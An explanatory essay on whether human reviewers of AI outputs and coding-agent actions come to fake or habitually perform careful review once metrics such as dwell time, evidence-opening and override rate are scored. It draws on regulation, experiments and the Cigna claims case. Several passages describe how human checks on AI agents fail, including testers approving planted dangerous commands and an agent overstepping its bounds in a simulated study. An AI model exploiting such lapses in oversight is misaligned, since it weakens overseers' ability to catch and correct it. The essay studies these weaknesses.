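# Do Overseers of AI Learn to Perform Engagement Once Their Oversight Is Scored?

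## What is scored when human review of AI is measured?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people check what an AI system produces or does and can approve, change or reject it. These reviewers, or overseers, include recruiters who look over an algorithm's ranking of applicants and radiologists who confirm or correct an automated reading of a scan. Most reviewers work on a screen, so their employers can log how long they looked at a case, whether they opened the file behind it and how often they disagreed with the AI. Regulators and researchers increasingly treat such records as evidence of oversight. The quality of that evidence depends partly on whether reviewers know how the records are used, because those who know can act in ways meant to produce a good record.

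### A hiring manager and a dashboard

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, described a typical arrangement in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report on automated recruitment. An employer uses a tool that scores each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager sees the score and a copy of the candidate's answers, and has been trained to review every score. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager rubber-stamped the red rejections, and that the law should treat them as solely automated decisions even though a person clicked the button.

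Review software can record a lot about such a click. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed protocol for joint work by people and AI agents, a reviewer can approve a draft, reject it with a reason, override it with a record of the exact changes, abstain, or escalate. In one example, based on an insurance-style claims process, a reviewer adds a missing policy detail to the agent's explanation, tags the reason for the edit and marks that the underlying coverage decision stands. The organization can later search overrides by tag, model version or reviewer role, and can separate edits that refine a decision from edits that replace it. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in companies' compliance with the EU's AI Act, checks for more basic fields: the system's identifier, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identifier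 and any risk flags, all kept for at least six months.

So the minimal record for a red candidate would hold a score, a rejection, the manager's name and a time. It would look the same whether the manager rejected the candidate carefully or carelessly. An employer needs more data to tell the difference, and there are several competing measures it could use.

| Measure | What it counts | What an analyst needs |
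|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | How long a case stays open on the reviewer's screen before a decision | Two timestamps |
| Evidence-opening | Whether the reviewer opened the documents or data behind the AI output | A log of clicks |
| Override rate | The share of AI outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects | A log of decisions |
| Catch rate | The share of the AI's actual errors that the reviewer stops | Decisions, plus the right answer for each case |
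| False override rate | The share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects | Decisions, plus the right answer for each case |

Dwell time, evidence-opening and override rate are behavioral metrics, which describe what a reviewer visibly does. Catch rate and false overrides measure whether the decision was right. They are much harder to obtain because somebody has to know the right answer. In hiring, employers may never learn it, because they don't find out how a rejected candidate would have done in the job.

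The override rate looks as if it might bridge the two groups, and a little arithmetic shows why it does so badly. Write *e* for the AI's error rate, *c* for the reviewer's catch rate and *f* for the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose the AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. One reviewer overrides those 50 and no others. Another overrides 50 outputs at random, which on average catches two or three errors and spoils 47 or 48 correct results. Both have an override rate of 5%, equal to the AI's error rate.

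The inference is safer when the override rate is zero. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known, non-zero error rate is not reviewing. The formula supports this over a long run of cases, because the override rate can be zero only if the catch rate is also zero. Over a short run, the inference can mislead because there may be no errors to catch. With an error rate of 1%, a batch of 50 cases has about a 60% chance of containing no errors.

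Performed engagement means producing the signs of careful review, deliberately or by habit, without exercising the judgment those signs should indicate. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, draws a similar distinction between ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, and substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions evidence and reasoning. *LAAF* attributes the shift from substantive to ceremonial review to overload and fluent AI output, neither of which involves a score. Reviewers can also make a sincere, visible effort and still miss defects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, though a log of their sessions would presumably show plenty of checking.

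Specialists define good oversight by its results. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) assess its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science center. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes a talk in which Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz say that an overseer must have enough control over the system, enough access to the relevant facts, and fitting intentions for the role. Software can log whether an override button existed and whether a file was available, but it can record very little about intentions, the condition that scoring is most likely to disturb.

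### Why anyone wants a score

Much of the demand comes from law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties and oversight, summarizes what those people must be able to do under Article 14(4): understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since that month had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

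The important word in Article 14 is "effectively". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human roles in AI systems, points out that a person can be a necessary link in every decision and still provide no meaningful oversight if they only rubber-stamp. Yet the Act mostly leaves open what effective oversight requires in practice. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar who spoke at the Dagstuhl seminar, noted that it has few specifications on technical design and leaves the developer mainly responsible for determining suitable measures. Her questions for discussion included when oversight counts as sufficiently effective and how technical standards could clarify the duty. An organization facing this uncertainty will look for something to show an inspector, and it already has a log. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log can meet part of the Act's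 separate recording duty, in Article 12, and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible.

Data protection law created an older and stronger incentive for lenders and employers to include a human in their decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest solely on automated processing, and involving a human can take a decision outside that restriction. Joint guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, warned that an organization cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automated profiles without any real influence on the result. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) recounts similar advice from the ICO and the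 European Data Protection Board that reviewers should take part in checking a recommendation and should not "routinely" apply it.

California sets a comparable test in its definition of human involvement. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. An employer can document knowledge and authority with training records and a job description, but the analysis of a particular case happens in the reviewer's head, and the log may be the only record of it.

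### What the British regulator asks for

The UK has gone furthest in specifying what such a trace should contain. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the UK GDPR has classed a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Under the regulator's draft guidance of March 31, 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (automated decision-making), the reviewer should assess the decision early enough to affect the outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data the decision is based on. These criteria apply to every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. The organization should also record how the reviewer took part.

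This guidance is not final. The ICO's consultation (2026) closed on May 29, and the regulator's *Technology* page listed the document as back at the drafting stage, with publication due in winter 2026. On September 30 a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions, according to the UK culture department's announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated November 13, still lists the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The final text will also inform a statutory code of practice, according to the overview page *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

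The regulator's audit toolkit is more concrete. Its page on *Human review* tells organizations to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons, and to record what the reviewer considered in making the final decision. Reviewers should have a manageable caseload, enough time, and the knowledge, authority and independence to challenge decisions, and the organization should reflect their reporting lines in job descriptions. One optional measure is mystery shopping, which means planting misleading information to see whether a reviewer's input is meaningful. The toolkit sets no target for dwell time or override rate.

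The caseload item deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it limits what any behavioral metric can mean. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, states the constraint as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of outputs that need review, *L* the time one proper review takes and *C* the reviewer time available. If a hiring manager has 400 applications, each worth six minutes, proper review takes 40 hours. A manager with ten hours can give each application 90 seconds, however conscientious they are. The paper cites evidence from patent offices that the squeeze has real effects: when promotion reduces the hours an examiner may spend on each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and the average grant is less valid. A short dwell time in an overloaded office is therefore a fact about staffing first and about the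 reviewer second.

The regulator wants records because employers' own descriptions have proved unreliable. The recruitment report drew on engagement with more than 30 employers, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most of those employers believed that their tools only supported decisions made by people. The evidence the ICO saw suggested otherwise, and the employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The draft impact assessment for the new guidance, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a government survey in which 84% of organizations using AI said they check its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. The survey does not strictly conflict with the recruitment findings, since it covers AI use in general and they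 cover one field. But an employer whose manager only glances at red candidates could also sincerely report checking the outputs.

### The metrics that researchers propose

Recent papers propose more measures than the regulators do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives indicators for each condition of competent review. For time, the indicators are median review time relative to the time allowed for a decision, and queue length. For vigilance, they are the override rate relative to the machine's measured error rate, and the catch rate on faults planted by the organization. The paper also proposes that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's, so that an analyst can count how often the two differ. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, cognitive load and recovery,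 because having an approval step proves little by itself. The Dagstuhl participants likewise named as measures the detection and overriding of erroneous outputs, adherence to oversight protocols, and long-term outcomes.

These proposals differ on whether longer review times are a good sign. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which proposes transparency measures for the leading AI developers, treats them as a warning, though many people would take them as a sign of care. Its measure is the time staff take to review and fix an issue after an AI monitor has correctly flagged it, and an increase suggests that a surge of flags is overwhelming them. This measure includes waiting and repair as well as reading, so it differs from dwell time, but a dashboard could easily label both "review time".

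Overrides raise a similar dispute. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a measurement framework for AI-assisted home search, holds that a healthy product shows meaningful overrides. It pairs them with an explanation engagement rate, a consumer version of evidence-opening that measures how often users read or expand the reasons for a recommendation. The framework treats users who accept many recommendations while ignoring the explanations as trusting the system without verifying it. Pairing the two measures is sensible and would also apply to a claims office or a hiring team, but the motive for opening explanations would be different there. Home buyers open them because they want a good house, and nobody grades them on it.

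More overrides do not necessarily mean better oversight. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce errors and biases, and the most demanding form of effectiveness in their framework requires overseers to intervene on wrong outputs while trusting the system where it works well. The formula above shows why an override rate cannot measure whether they do this. The rate can rise because the AI has got worse, because the reviewer catches more of its errors, or because the reviewer changes more outputs that were fine. Only the second is an improvement in review, and a reviewer who wants to look independent can easily do the third. Written reasons help somewhat because an auditor can read them, but reviewers write those for the record too. Gaube and colleagues also say that compliance criteria for oversight are difficult to turn into measurements and that standard evaluation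 methods may be inadequate.

### Three uses of the same number

Suppose the hiring manager's dashboard shows a median review time of four seconds for red candidates. How useful that figure is depends on who will act on it.

If the team uses the figure for private diagnosis, someone can ask why red candidates get so little time, discover the 400 applications, and hire help or change the tool. The manager gains nothing by altering the number and may be glad that somebody noticed the problem.

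In an appraisal, the figure affects the manager's rating, pay or job, which gives the manager a reason to care about the number itself. It is usually used alongside other measures that conflict with it. Gaube and colleagues describe productivity targets that reward the rapid acceptance of AI outputs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts a reviewer as having authority only if overriding the AI does not harm their career under a throughput metric. An employer who adds a dwell-time target to a throughput target asks reviewers to look longer and decide faster. Reviewers can meet both targets by leaving a window open and idle on a second screen.

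The incentives change again when the score is used for certification, which is a formal finding, by an outside body or the organization itself, that the organization meets a requirement such as human oversight. In an appraisal, the employer has an interest in finding out when a good score doesn't reflect real review. When the score supports a certificate, or an argument that a decision falls outside the rules on automated decisions, the employer and the reviewer both benefit from a figure that looks right. The employer also has more control over that figure than the reviewer does. It can choose which cases enter the average, or buy software that will not accept a decision in under 30 seconds.

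These uses overlap in practice. An override log that a team started for its own learning can end up in a manager's file a year later and in an auditor's sample after that. Reviewers respond to the use they expect, which may not be the one their employer intended.

### Four ways to respond to a score

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when authorities rely on it for control. In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more social decisions depend on a quantitative indicator, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Neither principle predicts how quickly a given measure will deteriorate, or how.

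Scoring can change a reviewer's behavior in very different ways. If the employer announces that the annual review will count how long the manager spends on red candidates and whether they open the evidence, the manager might exercise better judgment, as the employer hoped. They might read the answers, notice that the tool marks down people who write briefly, and rescue several good applicants.

Or the manager might move effort from unscored to scored work. They might read the red candidates' answers carefully but take the time from interview preparation, or from the amber candidates, whom the new score leaves out. Their engagement with the red candidates would be genuine rather than performed, but the hiring as a whole may get worse.

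Review can also lapse through habit. The manager begins by reading each file and after some months only opens it, because opening the file has become part of closing a case. The manager doesn't intend to deceive anyone and would say in good faith that they review every candidate. A manager who fakes review on purpose opens the file, answers email for long enough to make the review look real, and clicks reject.

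All four are forms of reactivity, a change in behavior caused by observation or measurement. Performed engagement covers two of them, habit and faking. In all four cases the dashboard would show longer dwell times and more opened files, so the employer cannot tell from the scored metrics which response it has got. If the employer could find out which rejections were mistakes, the catch rate on red candidates would distinguish better judgment from an empty routine. It would not reveal a shift of effort, because review of the red candidates really has improved. To detect that shift, somebody has to look at the amber candidates. Neither the behavioral log nor the catch rate distinguishes habit from faking, although the remedies differ. A warning about falsified records may deter a manager who fakes dwell time, but a manager with an empty routine will assume the warning is for somebody else.

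## Do these signals show judgment before anyone is scored on them?

Scoring can only spoil a metric that carried some information to begin with. The first question is therefore how closely reviewers' dwell time and override rate follow their catch rate when nobody has a reason to inflate them. Several recent experiments allow this comparison because the researchers knew which AI outputs were wrong. Most of them concern software or medicine, so their results apply only loosely to fields such as hiring, where usually nobody can establish the right answer.

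### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents are AI systems that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, Anthropic's agent Claude Code pauses before many actions and asks the user to approve or refuse them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of how well people use these prompts.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

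Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automated classifier that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the planted commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

Anthropic used this result to justify a product change, and the testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work may well be more careful. The decline over a session is also less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quick clickers from the start. Still, 13.6% would have to be a large underestimate for developers' oversight to be effective. The testers knew in general that they were being evaluated, and this did not make them vigilant. We can't tell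 whether it helped a little, because the study had no unobserved group.

Behavior in ordinary use is harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click reflexively, but grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97% of the commands are fine, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them. The approval rate alone therefore can't distinguish careful review from reflexive clicking, whereas the planted command let the testers do so.

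Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, 13 times the rate for individual commands. They may well read plans more closely, but a plan also gives them more to object to, and they may reject one only because they have thought of something better. A rejection rate, whether high or low, therefore depends on the quality and kind of thing under review as well as on the reviewer's attention.

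Both rates also omit people who have stopped answering permission prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. An override rate computed from the remaining prompts would measure the users who still wanted to see them.

A smaller experiment produced a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which overstepped its bounds. Those who had to approve every action let through 96 of 238 oversteps, a catch rate of about 60%. A plausible reason for the gap is that bad actions were more frequent in this experiment. A person who sees one every few prompts has reason to keep looking, whereas Anthropic's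 testers saw one in a whole session. If so, a catch rate measured where errors are common will overstate how well reviewers do where errors are rare.

Developers' own accounts suggest that their attention is selective. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permission requests, for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because they were reporting their own lapses. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

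Selective attention is a reasonable policy, but it makes average dwell time misleading. Suppose a developer spends one second on each of 50 requests to read a file and a full minute on one request to delete a database. A manager who saw only the median, one second, would conclude that the developer never reviews anything. But people may believe they are being selective when they are not. Most testers in Anthropic's test approved a clearly dangerous command, the sort of request that most survey respondents said they examine. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems wears down the abilities that oversight requires. If they are right, a developer's sincere report of careful reading could become outdated without the developer noticing.

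### What the override rate leaves open

The override-rate formula, *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*, makes the problem with the 97% figure precise. Take a good but imperfect reviewer who catches 80% of errors (*c*) and wrongly changes 1% of correct outputs (*f*), working with an AI that errs in 5% of cases (*e*):

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0495

The good reviewer overrides 4.95% of outputs. Someone who overrides the same share at random catches about one error in twenty. The table shows both reviewers over 10,000 outputs, then the good reviewer after a software update has cut the AI's error rate to 1%.

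| Reviewer | AI errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs changed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reviewer | 500 | 400 | 95 | 4.95% |
| Random overrides | 500 | about 25 | about 470 | 4.95% |
| Good reviewer, better AI | 100 | 80 | 99 | 1.79% |

After the update, the override rate falls by almost two thirds, although the reviewer is as good as before. A manager watching the dashboard might suspect complacency. More than half of the remaining overrides are mistakes, because the reviewer sees many more correct outputs that could be wrongly overridden.

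The rate does have one firm use. Every caught error is an override, so the catch rate cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate:

*c* ≤ override rate ÷ *e*

If one permission prompt in ten deserved refusal and users refused 3% of all prompts, they caught at most 30% of the bad ones. An override rate can therefore show that reviewers are missing errors, but only when it is below the error rate *e* and someone has a decent estimate of *e*. A high override rate normally cannot show that reviewers are catching errors, because every override could be a mistake unless they override more outputs than the AI got right.

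### Physicians who judged before they saw the AI's answer

Reviewers could also commit to an answer before they see the machine's, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students.

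Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told participants that the system had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but they had edited its recommendations to get steadily worse. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half listened, gave their own classification and a confidence rating, and could revise both after seeing the recommendation.

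Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, accepting every recommendation would have scored 90%, so on balance the physicians' overrides did harm. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so every override was correct and the override rate equaled the catch rate, at 58%. Choosing at random between the two possible answers would have produced an override rate of 50%, but most managers who saw 58% on a dashboard would take it as a sign of strong independence.

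The result for the group that judged first is more troubling. Their accuracy before they saw the AI's recommendation did not decline significantly across the four blocks, but their final accuracy fell to 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. The AI was wrong on every recording in that block, so participants who switched to its answer gave up a correct one.

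So a log of first judgments would have shown real, competent engagement, even though the final decisions were little better than chance. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI. Their confidence in their first classifications dropped before their trust in the AI did, even though those classifications had not become less accurate. After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed them.

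The two groups had only 24 people each, and in the last block the researchers also mismatched the sound and its visual display as an extra sign of malfunction, so the AI's errors were not the only thing that changed. The blocks always came in the same order, and real systems seldom fail this fast or this completely. The trial is reasonable evidence that judging first does not reliably protect a decision, but only weak evidence that it makes decisions worse. Earlier, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that cognitive forcing techniques, which include judging first, can reduce overreliance on AI. The effect may depend on the task, or on how much people trust their own first answer.

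### Checks that could not have found the fault

Evidence-opening has a similar weakness, since a reviewer may open the right file but look for the wrong thing in it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how often this happened among 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Each participant received six short Python programming tasks. The agent wrote code that was correct, code that visibly failed the supplied checks, or code with a silent defect that passed them. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality, so code could pass them and still be wrong.

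Participants left usable results for 71 silent defects. In 65 of those cases, or 92%, they did at least one thing beyond the compulsory check, such as rerunning an example, testing an input of their own or questioning the agent. They fixed 28 of the defects, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the other attempts stopped:

- In 23 cases the extra checking was generic, for instance rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work.
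- In 40 cases participants examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect.
- In five of the 35 cases they had that evidence in front of them and did not see what it meant.
- They recognized the defect in the other 30 cases and fixed it in 26. Participants resolved two more defects by inspecting and editing the code directly.

One task involved a function that was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund reveals the defect because the balance should be zero, while a test with a canceled charge looks thorough but reveals nothing. Software can easily count tests, but the count wouldn't distinguish between these two.

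Participants completed three tasks, saw how their solutions had done, and then completed three more. They did some extra checking in 91.7% of silent-defect cases in the first three tasks and 91.4% in the last three, but the share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They had learned to check better, perhaps through the feedback or practice, and a measure of whether they had checked at all would have missed the improvement.

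Asking reviewers how sure they were would not have helped much either. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Skill mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. How often people used AI agents made no detectable difference. The difficulty of the fault mattered most, with success ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A reviewer's catch rate on a handful of cases can therefore reflect the cases as much as the reviewer.

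Interviews with developers help explain why weak checks feel sufficient. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the result, many treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the changes for anything odd. The researchers regard these habits as necessary adaptations to having more code than anyone could read in full, which is probably fair.

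Two of the interviewees would be very hard to tell apart in a log because both opened everything, but only one had the knowledge to judge what they were reading. That interviewee approves every line of serious code because colleagues will make decisions that rely on knowing exactly how it works. The other had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

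The log can also miss good oversight. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that much of the oversight took place before there was any output to review. Developers listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it, and cut large jobs into pieces small enough to test. A developer who has done this well needs less time to review the output, so a metric that only counts activity after the output appears will give some of the best-prepared developers the lowest scores.

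### Does a longer look find more errors?

Dwell time has the best evidence of the three behavioral metrics, though that evidence is still modest. In the coding-agent experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The link remained after adjustment for participant and task order. But part of the five-minute gap must be time spent repairing the defect and testing the repair after finding it, so the gap does not measure what five more minutes of reading would have achieved.

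Time spent without typing was a more suggestive signal. Participants went without typing for 62% of the time when they resolved a defect and 43% when they missed it. The amount of typing and cursor movement did not distinguish the two outcomes. Participants may have been reading and thinking during the pauses, but the keyboard would also have been idle if they had stepped away. More elaborate sensors did no better. The eye-tracking results changed direction when Dissanayake and colleagues compared each participant with themselves, and heart and breathing data from a watch did not distinguish success from failure.

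Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, found a similar association among students using a tool that suggests code as they type. The tool occasionally tested whether they were thinking about the suggestions. Students who dwelt longer did better on these tests, and those who accepted more suggestions did worse. Nobody was grading the students' dwell time, as far as the published account indicates, so this is a fair example of the metric before anyone is scored on it. It carries some information about engagement, but passing an attention test is not the same as catching the tool's mistakes.

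Other experiments suggest that slower decisions are not necessarily more accurate. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who faced higher stakes took longer to decide but tended to defer more often to the AI when it was wrong, though this second result was a trend and not a firm finding. If it holds, employers could be mistaken to read long deliberation as resistance to automation bias, because worried people may deliberate at length and then accept the AI's answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied the kind of explanation given with an AI's prediction. Participants responded much more slowly when the explanation was extremely persuasive. Their reliance on the AI also differed between kinds of explanation, but their accuracy did not. A company that changed the wording of its AI's explanations could therefore see dwell times rise across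 a department with no gain in judgment.

In some radiology studies, by contrast, people looked for less time and did at least as well. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, median reading time per case fell from 6.0 seconds to 3.0 with AI support, without a significant change in diagnostic accuracy. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, average reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136, while the share of aneurysms that readers found rose from 88% to 97%. The least experienced readers found all of the aneurysms, up from 69%. They also correctly cleared fewer of the healthy patients, 66% instead of 81%, but the sample was so small that this difference could be chance.

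These two studies compare reading with and without an AI, but they do not measure how well readers catch the AI's errors, so they cannot show that fast review is good oversight. They do show that dwell time can fall for innocent reasons, since a tool that points to the right part of an image saves the reader the search. They also show that the same review time can mean different things in different tasks. One ultrasound reader had a median of two seconds per case, which would be far too short for a brain scan in the other study.

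Comparisons within one person and one kind of task are better supported. In the coding-agent study, participants rated themselves as more thorough when they had spent longer than usual for them on a task, and those ratings were higher for defects they caught than for defects they missed. Between participants, time and self-rated thoroughness had no significant relationship. A manager therefore has reason to ask about a reviewer who takes half their normal time over a familiar kind of case, but not about one who is simply faster than a colleague.

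### 1.2 seconds per claim

Some reviews are so short that we can infer, without any theory of attention, that no real review took place. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum documented an extreme case at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Its PXDX system compared each claim with a list of tests and procedures it accepted for particular diagnoses, and flagged those that did not match. Company doctors then denied the flagged claims in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. PXDX was a fairly simple algorithm, more than a decade old, but the doctors' role resembled that of any reviewer who signs off an automated recommendation.

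Laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and regulators expect that doctor to examine the patient's records. Former employees said that doctors using Cigna's PXDX system did not see those records. One described submitting 50 denials in about 10 seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings.

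The average alone is enough to test much of that dispute. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. If opening a patient's file, reading the relevant part and comparing it with the coverage policy takes at least a minute, the doctors could have properly reviewed at most 6,000 claims, or 2% of the total, even if they spent no time on the rest. In general, the share of cases receiving at least *t* seconds cannot exceed the average time divided by *t*. This limit doesn't depend on how the time was distributed or on what any doctor was thinking.

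Choosing *t* is the step that requires judgment. The ultrasound reader's two seconds were not much longer than Cigna's 1.2, yet that reader was looking at the evidence. Review time is decisive only when compared with what the review has to include. An insurer's doctor has to open and read a record, which nobody does in a second. An evidence log can support the same conclusion more directly, because a reviewer who never opened the file and had no other access to its contents did not review it.

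A claim that stayed on the screen for ten minutes may have had ten minutes of thought or none, and an opened file may have gone unread. Dwell time and evidence-opening are therefore better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. Even this use requires keeping the low values in the data. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which people judged listings with AI advice, required every participant to stay on the page for at least 20 seconds. That may be sensible in a laboratory, but an employer who set such a minimum would lose the very short times that reveal approval without review.

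Cigna's figure was revealing partly because its doctors had no reason to inflate it. Every month they received a scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared, so any pressure from it was to work faster. If the scorecard had shown average review time instead, a doctor could have opened a batch of 50 claims, left for an hour and then signed, and the record would have shown 72 seconds of review for each patient.

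## Why might scoring produce the signal without the judgment?

When a doctor could leave a batch of claims open instead of reading them, economists typically treat the doctor's attention as scarce and ask how a reward changes the way the doctor divides it among tasks. Sociologists who study rankings and audits are more interested in how a whole organization comes to mistake the record for the work, often without anyone intending to cheat.

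### Two uses for the same attention

Take a reviewer who can spend attention in two ways. They can judge, which means reading the evidence, comparing it with the AI's output and deciding. Or they can do things that improve the record and do nothing for the decision, such as opening a file and leaving it unread. Write *j* for the minutes spent judging and *s* for the minutes spent only on the signal. The employer sees neither, just a score:

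score = *aj* + *bs*

Here a minute of judging adds *a* points to the score, and a minute of signal-making adds *b* points. Because judging also raises the score, the score can be informative until someone attaches a reward to it.

This is a small version of the multitask model in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which was built to explain why so many employees get a fixed wage even when their employer could measure some of their work. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favor of the basic skills on the test. Incentive pay therefore affects how workers divide their attention among tasks as well as how hard they work. The full model allows for many tasks, noisy measures and risk-averse workers. It also covers measures that workers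 can manipulate, such as accounting figures or, here, review time, which a reviewer can inflate by leaving a browser tab idle.

Suppose each point is worth *w* to the reviewer, through a bonus, a rating or job security. The reviewer also cares about getting decisions right. Let *m* be the value they place on one more minute of judging, apart from any effect on the score. This value falls as *j* grows, because the first minutes on a case usually matter most. Another minute of judging then brings the reviewer *wa* + *m*, and another minute of signal-making brings *wb*. If both draw on the same attention, a reviewer who does some of each will shift minutes between them until the two returns are equal:

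*wa* + *m* = *wb*, which gives *m* = *w*(*b* − *a*)

If signal-making raises the score faster than judging does, *b* is larger than *a*, and a stronger incentive (a larger *w*) raises the right-hand side. The reviewer restores the balance by judging less, which raises *m*. If judging raises the score faster, the reviewer has no reason to make empty signals, and a stronger incentive encourages more judging. The exchange rates *a* and *b* therefore determine whether attention moves toward judging or away from it, and the size of the reward determines how far it moves.

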